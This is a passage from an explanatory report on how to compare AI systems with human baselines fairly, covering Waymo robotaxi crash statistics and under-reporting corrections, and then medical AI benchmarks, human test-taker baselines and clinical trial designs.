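NHTSA warns in the same document that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Suppose a driver turning left across a fast road misjudges a gap and hits an oncoming car. The critical reason is the driver's decision, but a left-turn signal, a lower speed limit or automatic brakes might have prevented the crash. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, because it is rarely the last thing to go wrong. The investigators also didn't inspect the vehicles in detail, so they could easily have missed mechanical faults. A Maine resident still cited the figures to state legislators to argue against vehicle inspections.

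Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, asked the Transportation Department in 2022 to stop using the statistic. She argued that blaming drivers relieves everyone else of responsibility for safety.

The 94% figure also doesn't show how many crashes driverless cars would prevent. These cars can make their own mistakes, and human drivers can still run into them. In 2020, IIHS estimated that automation would prevent only about a third of crashes unless companies designed the cars to drive more cautiously than people. A driver with better senses who never got drunk or fell asleep would avoid roughly that third. An industry group replied that companies would program their cars to obey traffic laws, which would also prevent crashes caused by speeding and illegal maneuvers.

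Under NHTSA's categories, failures to notice something, together with sleep and similar lapses, were the critical reason for about 45% of all crashes. Bad decisions, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap, were the critical reason for another 31%. A car designed to notice everything but take the same risks as people could address at most 45% of crashes, while one designed to also drive more cautiously could address up to 76%.

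None of these percentages measures how often people crash. If drivers became ten times safer, their mistakes could still be the critical reason in 94% of the remaining crashes.

### Deciding what counts as a crash

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) gives human crash rates for the areas around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, based on public crash and mileage records from 2022. All six authors worked at Waymo. They calculated rates at several levels of severity, from any property damage up to death, because driverless-car operators and human drivers report different kinds of crashes.

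Until June 2025, US rules required driverless car companies to report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, even slight damage. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, typically $1,000. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph.

Comparing all driverless crashes with only police-reported human crashes can reverse the result. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo appears to crash 83% more often. But the researchers judged that only 64 of the 372 were serious enough for a reasonable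 person to report them to the police. That gives Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate.

Towing is an unfair test of severity, though it looks more objective, because driverless companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the driverless company's vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, but no backing crashes are left if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

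Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless-car company counts only its own cars' miles, so an equally safe fleet would also report one crash per 100 miles. Comparing that with one crash per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as people. In 2022, US police reports covered 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second rate is the right baseline for a fleet.

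### Correcting for crashes that nobody reported

People don't report every crash that they should. To estimate the true number, researchers divide the reported crashes by the share that gets reported:

estimated crashes = reported crashes ÷ (1 − share unreported)

Scanlon and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that police never hear about 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of crashes with nonfatal injuries. Another study, which used recordings of everyday driving, put the share for damage-only crashes at 84%. If police know of 100 damage-only crashes, the true number is 250 by the first estimate and 625 by the second. A company that used the second estimate would make the human baseline for minor crashes two and a half times as high as it would be under the first.

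The correction for injury crashes is smaller, turning 100 reported crashes into about 147. Waymo applies it to the human rate for crashes with any injury, which raises that rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower than the corrected human rate and 74% lower than the uncorrected one. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of under-reporting may not fit every city. It doesn't correct for under-reporting of airbag crashes or serious injuries, so the human baselines for those could be slightly too low.

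Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by removing minor crashes from the driverless data instead of adjusting the human data. All three authors read the company's account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This judgment is subjective, but they counted the "maybe" cases as reportable, which raised Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out had been wrongly excluded.

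Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply a written version of the same test, and it classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its crash rate would be 61% below the human rate instead of 68%. Both methods could miss crashes if companies leave out important facts. In 512 cases, another part of the report named a police agency. In nearly half of these, the model classed the crash as not reportable and the written account didn't mention the police.

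### Matching the city, road, vehicle and hour

Crash rates vary so much by place that a national average is a poor baseline, so Scanlon and colleagues used local records. They also left out freeways, because driverless taxis didn't yet carry passengers on them, and excluded trucks and motorcycles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since added freeway baselines, but Waymo's published results still cover only surface streets.

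The human baseline needs to reflect where in a city a fleet drives, especially if the fleet spends most of its time in the busiest part. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5.2. If the fleet crashes four times per million miles, its rate is 43% higher than the city average but 23% lower than the matched rate. *Dynamic benchmarks* sets out a method for this adjustment, and Waymo uses it to weight the human rate by where its cars drive.

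The adjustment seems to matter most in San Francisco. This table compares Waymo's human baselines for injury crashes per million miles with those of Teoh and colleagues, who used whole urban areas and did not correct for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's baseline | The same without its under-reporting correction | Baseline in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
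| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Once the correction is removed, Waymo's and the IIHS's baselines are almost identical for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high for San Francisco. Most of that gap probably comes from comparing dense city streets with a whole urban region, though the two teams also used different years and methods. Waymo's approach is better in principle because its cars drive on the dense streets, but it makes the size of its advantage in San Francisco depend heavily on the weighting. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures, for an earlier period, imply 76% fewer.

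Waymo hasn't adjusted its human baseline for time of day. People crash more often per mile late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages. The human baseline is too low if Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, which would make Waymo safer than it appears, and too high if they do less. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, but nobody has published the mileage needed to interpret those shares.

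### Waymo's results through June 2026

In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied these baselines to Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, through October 2023. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. Later papers give the reduction as 80%. Waymo's rate was based on only about three crashes, so one more would explain the difference between 85% and 80%.

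By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
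| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The result for serious injuries is the least certain, because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and leaves a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

The airbag result has stayed stable as mileage has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* covered 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024 and reported 13 airbag crashes, 83% fewer than the 78 that Waymo's baseline predicted.

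The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers cause many of them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. A robotaxi that never made a mistake would still have crashes like these as long as it shared the road with human drivers.

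### Checks from outside the company

Waymo employees wrote the baseline papers, and Waymo has an interest in a high human baseline. But it publishes the miles driven in each area and the federal report number of every crash, so others can repeat its calculations or replace its assumptions.

The IIHS study is the most useful outside check. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. The study relies on Waymo's mileage data and on crash accounts written by the companies, so it isn't fully independent. Teoh and Kidd also worked with Waymo employees to write the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for such studies. Agreeing on methods is generally good, but any problem that both groups overlook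 could affect both sets of results.

In the study, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate in Austin and only 35% lower in San Francisco. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about 560,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

San Francisco's figure probably reflects gaps in the human data. Some California police agencies don't report all their damage-only crashes to the state. More than half of the human crashes recorded in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If the true share in San Francisco were also 29%, the human crash rate there would be about 4.4 per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's rate would be 65% below that. Part of the difference between the cities could also come from Arizona's lower reporting threshold of $300.

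Another criticism is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants. Jang looked at serious crashes across all the driverless companies and found that 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Driving empty makes a crash less likely to injure someone but doesn't affect how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars don't explain most of the reduction.

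The companies' accounts can also make their cars look less responsible for crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, given only the written accounts, classified seven of them that way. The IIHS researchers used similar accounts to decide which vehicle had struck the other, so they may have made the same mistake in some cases.

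Waymo's results are also weak evidence about other companies' safety. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human benchmark over about a million miles, while cars from another company, Cruise, crashed much more often than the benchmark over about 750,000 miles. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

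Cruise had used a different kind of baseline, drawn from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving. Its *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* describes the study, which two university institutes carried out with General Motors, Cruise's owner. The study avoids most of the under-reporting problem because it recorded the driving directly, and its drivers were doing the same job as robotaxis. But 5.6 million miles is far too few for a reliable rate of serious injuries. At Waymo's baseline of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about one over that distance.

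### Insurance claims as a second source

Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

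The comparison also has weaknesses. Claims don't measure how badly anyone was hurt, and people don't claim for every dent. These were liability claims, which depend partly on who was at fault, so they would miss some crashes that other drivers caused, whereas police-based crash rates include crashes regardless of fault. Both sources show large reductions despite their different flaws, which is reassuring.

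Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Dividing the two sets of results suggests that drivers of newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Newer vehicles therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". His conclusion, like Waymo's figures, is based on a comparison with average drivers, not careful ones.

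### How many miles would it take to judge deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one even if it is no safer than people. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to go. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate as people, then:

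chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)

After 100 million miles, that chance is e^(−1.09), or about 34%, so a clean record wouldn't mean much. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, the chance has to fall to 5%. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the fleet needs enough miles for people to have caused about three deaths:

miles needed = 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million = about 275 million

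A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million.

The national fatality rate is the wrong baseline for Waymo's cars because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS study, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need about 136 million miles to show that its rate is lower than that, compared with 275 million for the national rate. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles.

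People driving 271.3 million miles at that rate would be in about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Any number of the three crashes in its most serious category, from none to all, could have been fatal. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as people, the chance of one or fewer would be about 2%, of two or fewer about 6%, and of three or fewer about 15%. Fewer than two would therefore be fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes, but three would not.

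Small improvements take many more miles to detect than large ones. By the kind of sample-size calculation Scanlon and colleagues use, a fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers would need about 390 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference, while a fleet with 20% fewer would need about 8 billion. Companies also change their software many times over such distances, so the total covers both old and new versions.

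Local baselines for deaths already exist, but automated vehicles haven't yet driven enough miles to be compared with them. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives baselines for the 50 most populous US urban areas. Waymo has also simulated how its system would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can't reveal deaths from situations its designers didn't think to include.

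### What medicine can copy

Medical AI companies could publish exposure data, as Waymo does. A company whose system writes prescriptions could release the number of orders it handles each month at each hospital, along with an anonymized list of every known injury. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports from all driverless car companies, and health regulators could similarly require counts of orders or consultations. Hospitals could also report several levels of harm side by side, and weight the human baseline to match the patients the AI is used for.

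Correcting for unreported harm would be much harder in hospitals than in driving. Police learn of roughly 68% of injury crashes, so researchers multiply the reported number by about 1.5. In the Dutch hospitals described earlier, reports, complaints and claims captured only 18 of 498 adverse events. The equivalent correction would multiply reported harm by about 28, and a small error in the reporting rate would greatly change the result, so hospitals would have to review records instead.

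Driving studies can also count every crash, whoever was at fault, without determining whether each death was preventable, because almost nobody who dies in a crash would have died that day anyway. By contrast, many hospital patients would die even with perfect care. If 3.1% of hospital deaths are preventable, as the Yale meta-analysis estimated, an AI that prevented all of them would lower the hospital death rate by only 3.1%.

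## Measuring people and AI on the same test cases

Harm in hospitals is so hard to count that researchers often compare doctors and AI by giving both the same written cases. This avoids several problems with reviewing medical records. Every case has an agreed answer, the AI doesn't get easier patients, and nobody has to guess what would have happened with different care.

To produce a human baseline this way, researchers choose the cases, recruit people to attempt them, decide on the time and tools allowed, and score the answers by the same rules as the AI's. A poor choice at any step can make people look better or worse than they are.

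### Who takes the test and how hard they try

*Do You See Me* (2025), a test of visual perception, based its human baseline on seven people aged 25 to 35. Each spent about 70 minutes on the questions and received a food voucher worth two hours at the local minimum wage. If people's scores on such a test have a standard deviation of ten points, the average of seven scores has a margin of error of about nine points either way. An AI that scored five points above that average could still be below the true human average. The participants were also young and had no history of eye problems, so they may see better than the general public.

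The human average also depends on how hard participants try. Suppose attentive people get 90% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but one participant in five clicks at random and gets 25%. The average falls to 77%, so an AI that scored 80% would appear to beat people who score 90% when they try.

Comparisons with small human baselines can still favor people over AI. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on matters such as patient privacy and resistance to manipulation. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and on average did better than the four AI models selected for comparison.

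### Microsoft's diagnostic puzzles

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found that AI far outperformed doctors. The study turned 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. One language model, which has the full case file, supplies the answers and test results. Another scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

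Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another looks for cheaper tests.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, a cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, the most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

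The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI systems' scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain why the AI systems scored higher, because they tended to do better on the newest cases than on the full set. Chance doesn't explain it either, because a score of about 85% on 56 cases has a margin of error of about nine points, and the best doctor scored 41%.

The main objections concern the conditions the doctors worked under. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, who might refer patients like these to a specialist. The researchers also barred them from using search engines, AI or any other online medical source. This was reasonable because a search could have turned up the published case, but a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up and ask colleagues. The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers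 asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge the limits on specialists and tools and call their measure of doctors' performance a "first-order approximation". They also ask whether AI should compete with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

A team's score on these cases would depend on how the journal chose them. The journal could publish a diagnosis for every patient only because doctors had eventually found one, perhaps too late to help some of them. In that sense, the specialists and pathologists involved scored 100%. But 100% is no fairer a baseline than 20%, because the journal wouldn't have chosen a case that nobody had solved. An ordinary hospital team would presumably score somewhere in between, but the study didn't test one.

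### Why 20% and 85% are not success rates in practice

The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, so the doctors' score doesn't mean that they misdiagnose 80% of their patients. In ordinary family practice in England, as described earlier, reviewers found missed chances to diagnose in 4.3% of consultations.

A big lead on rare puzzles can also disappear among ordinary patients. Suppose that 100 of a clinic's 10,000 patients are as puzzling as the journal's, and that doctors and the AI do as well on those as they did in Microsoft's test. Suppose also that doctors misdiagnose 3% of the other patients and the AI misdiagnoses 4%:

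| | Doctors' errors | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 puzzling patients | 80 | 15 |
| 9,900 ordinary patients | 297 | 396 |
| All 10,000 patients | 377 | 411 |

The AI makes 65 fewer errors on the puzzles but 99 more on the other patients. The 3% and 4% are invented, and the AI might well be better with ordinary patients too. Nori and colleagues say they don't know whether its advantage extends to common conditions. None of their 304 patients was healthy, so they couldn't measure how often the AI diagnoses a disease in healthy people.

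### What a written case gives away

Test cases can leak information that a doctor wouldn't have in practice. Most obviously, an AI may have read the published answer during training. Nori and colleagues checked for this by keeping the 56 newest cases hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of those cases came out after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older ones, which is good evidence that it wasn't just remembering answers.

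Other leaks of information are harder to prevent. Anyone taking the test knows that each case has an answer, and probably an interesting one, whereas a doctor in a clinic doesn't know which of the day's patients, if any, has something rare.

A clinician has also already selected the facts that matter. One of Microsoft's puzzles begins with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever and failing lungs. The opening gives only one blood result, an unusually high share of red cells. A real chart might contain dozens of results, most of them irrelevant, and the doctor would have to notice that one.

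Making the puzzles interactive reduces this problem, because players have to ask for most of the facts. But in the first version, when a player ordered a test that the article didn't mention, the model replied "Not Available", which hinted that the player was on the wrong track. The researchers then had the model invent a plausible result. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially inappropriate, but decided that none gave away the diagnosis. Still, the model has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result, so the result may fit the disease more neatly than a real one would.

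These clues help both people and AI, but not necessarily equally. A tidy list of findings suits a system that can recall thousands of rare diseases, but it doesn't test a doctor's ability to notice that a patient looks ill or has left something out.

### Scoring the harm in a recommendation

Microsoft's headline score also counts all wrong answers equally, whether a diagnosis identifies the right kind of disease but the wrong cause or would probably lead to harmful treatment.

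*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a test that weights mistakes by severity. The test consists of 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that doing it could. Severe errors have a weight of 24, moderate ones 8 and mild ones 1.

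In this invented case, the weights reverse the ranking of two treatment plans:

| What the patient needs | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency referral | 24 | Missing | Included |
| Two important tests | 8 each | Both | One |
| Four pieces of minor advice | 1 each | All four | None |
| Share of the seven actions included | | 86% | 29% |
| Share of the total weight included | | 45% | 73% |

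The share of the total weight included is called recall. The full score, known as F1, combines it with precision, which is the weighted share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If neither plan recommends anything inappropriate, both have a precision of 100%. Plan A then scores about 63% and Plan B about 84%.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because those values produced stable rankings of the models, not because they found a severe error to be 24 times as bad as a mild one, so a hospital could reasonably use different weights.

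The latest results cover models from the first half of 2026. Following an AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

The researchers also had 101 generalist doctors write plans for six cases each. For two cases they could use search engines and medical references but not AI, for two they had a chatbot running GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The first condition is a much fairer human baseline than Microsoft's, because the doctors could look things up. Doctors scored higher with the chatbot than without AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions from the chatbot.

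The scoring method may exaggerate the AI's lead. An AI model marked the plans, and it often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Doctors may leave out routine advice, such as telling the patient to come back if symptoms get worse. AI models also drew up the list of actions for the specialists to rate, so a doctor might get no credit for a good action missing from that list. The marking itself seems sound, though, because the AI marker agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

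NOHARM has some leakage too, because the researchers picked questions that contained enough detail and specialists added missing facts to some of them. Wu and colleagues warn that the scores are not rates of harm in practice. A 2.9% rate of potentially severe errors doesn't mean that 29 of every 1,000 patients would suffer severe harm, because these cases aren't typical and a doctor might reject the bad advice.

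### Getting the answer right every time

A model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. To pass a family, a model must get all four right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 86% of the families.

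People are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders used the same marking guide but hardly agreed with one another, and gave different marks when they regraded the same work. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

A fair comparison therefore needs to give people the same repeat test. Suppose a doctor gets 95% of cases right on a single try. If the mistakes are random slips, the chance of getting the same case right four times in a row is:

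0.95⁴ = 81%

If the doctor always gets the same 5% of cases wrong, the doctor's score on the repeat test stays at 95%. An AI that scores 97% on a single try and 86% on the repeat test would be more consistent than the first doctor but less consistent than the second. Comparing the AI's 86% with the doctors' single-try score of 95% would make the AI look less reliable than both.

Repeating a test is harder with people because they remember their answers, as many of the students did in Baron and Hershey's experiment on outcome bias. Researchers could wait several weeks or change details that shouldn't affect the answer. Wu and colleagues wrote ten such variations of each NOHARM case. Every model did worse on the variations than on the originals, but the doctors saw only the originals, so we don't know whether they would have done worse too.

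How researchers choose the questions also affects whether people or AI look more reliable. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five AI models had failed it in four tries. Suppose a person and a model each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, but a different 50. On a test made from the model's failures, the model would score zero and the person 100%, and a test made from the person's failures would reverse those scores. Humanity's First Exam selects questions that are hard for AI, while the journal's puzzles are hard for doctors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, argues that researchers should establish what people can solve independently of how models perform.

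### What to report about a human baseline

STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its rules for human baselines would work for medicine too. A report should give:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, with a margin of error, and any differences between their test and the AI's
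- how much time they had, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well

A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

The standard draws on work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on human baselines in AI testing. As McCaslin and colleagues summarize it, samples are often too small, and researchers sometimes shorten the human test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. Some researchers report that a model is above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many participants a study needs.

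Several of these details differ between the two medical studies:

| | Microsoft's study | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 generalists | 101 generalists |
| Cases per doctor | 36 on average | 6 |
| Tools allowed without AI | No online sources | Search engines and medical references |
| Difference from the AI's test | The AI attempted 248 more cases | Only the AI got the variations |

Recruitment can also affect the result. Wu and colleagues recruited their doctors through social media and hospital mailing lists, and 47 of the 101 said they used AI often or daily. Doctors who rarely use AI might benefit either less or more from a chatbot.

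In weapons testing, McCaslin and colleagues worry that a badly run human test will make AI look more dangerous than it is, because a model that matches experts is a warning sign. In medicine, the same mistake makes AI look better than it is. A company that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to recruit strong human participants for the weapons test and weak ones for the medical test.

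Companies often leave out details about the AI's side of the test too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models against STREAM and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published AI test results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model and a test, only one organization had reported a result, so it couldn't be checked against another organization's.

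## Running a fair comparison in real use

Test cases can't show how many real patients come to harm when treated by doctors or by an AI system. To find out, researchers need to count harm in both groups over the same period, in the same kind of patients and by the same method. The people who judge the cases shouldn't know whether an AI was involved.

### Searching equally hard for both sides' errors

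Comparing an AI's detailed log with staff reports makes the AI look dangerous, as noted earlier, and the bias can be large. Suppose doctors and an AI each injure 100 of 10,000 patients. Reviewers with the AI's complete log find 90 of its injuries. The hospital counts the doctors' injuries from incident reports, which capture about 14% of harm by the federal inspectors' estimate described earlier. The result is 90 injuries against 14:

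apparent ratio = true ratio × share of AI harm found ÷ share of human harm found

= 1 × 0.90 ÷ 0.14 = 6.4

The AI looks more than six times as dangerous as the doctors, although they are equally safe. If it injured only half as many patients, it would still look three times as dangerous. The comparison is instead biased in the AI's favor if a company hears of its AI's errors only through complaints while the hospital reviews its doctors' records in full.

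The simplest remedy is to leave the log out of the main comparison and follow up every patient the same way. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that did this at clinics in Kenya. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit, without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. When a patient reported a problem, two family physicians independently judged a standard summary that didn't reveal the clinician's group. If they couldn't agree, a third decided.

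Hiding the AI's involvement is harder when judges read the original notes, because AI can change how people write. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how well its blinding worked at two clinics in Nigeria. Physicians compared two care plans for each patient, one written before the health worker saw AI feedback and one revised afterward. They guessed which was which somewhat better than chance, and they tended to favor the plan they thought had AI help. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

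The physicians also tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly. For the first few weeks, a software error always put the unassisted plan first, which would have biased the ratings in the AI's favor. The researchers left those weeks out of their analysis of the ratings and randomized the order from then on.

### From silent running to randomized trials

In silent running, the AI analyzes data from real patients, but clinicians don't see its output. Researchers can compare its recommendations with what the clinicians did for the same patients. This carries little risk, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would follow the advice or whether patients would benefit.

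That gap can be large. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw the alerts with others for whom the tool ran silently. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts made little difference. After Penda made the tool more reliable and coached its clinicians, the share fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

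Silent running can also raise an ethical problem. One patient in the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, died after a visit in which the hidden tool had raised several red alerts. Researchers should decide before they start whether anyone will watch for alerts like these.

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI could send a mammogram to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an interval from no difference to 9% more. The design needs fewer patients because each woman serves as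 her own comparison, but it can't show how radiologists behave when they can see the AI's results.

A before-and-after study measures the AI in use, but its result also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose serious harm falls from 100 to 80 per 10,000 admissions after a hospital installs an AI system. If harm fell from 100 to 90 over the same period at similar hospitals without the system, the AI probably accounts for only half of the improvement. Hospitals may also buy such a system after an unusually bad year, and the following year would probably have been better anyway.

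A staggered rollout deals with this by having hospitals start using the AI on different dates, ideally in random order. The hospitals still waiting show what would have happened without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes such a trial, called a stepped-wedge trial, at four stroke centers. An AI looked for blocked brain arteries on scans and alerted the treatment team. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the AI. The trial was large enough to measure delays but not to show whether more patients recovered.

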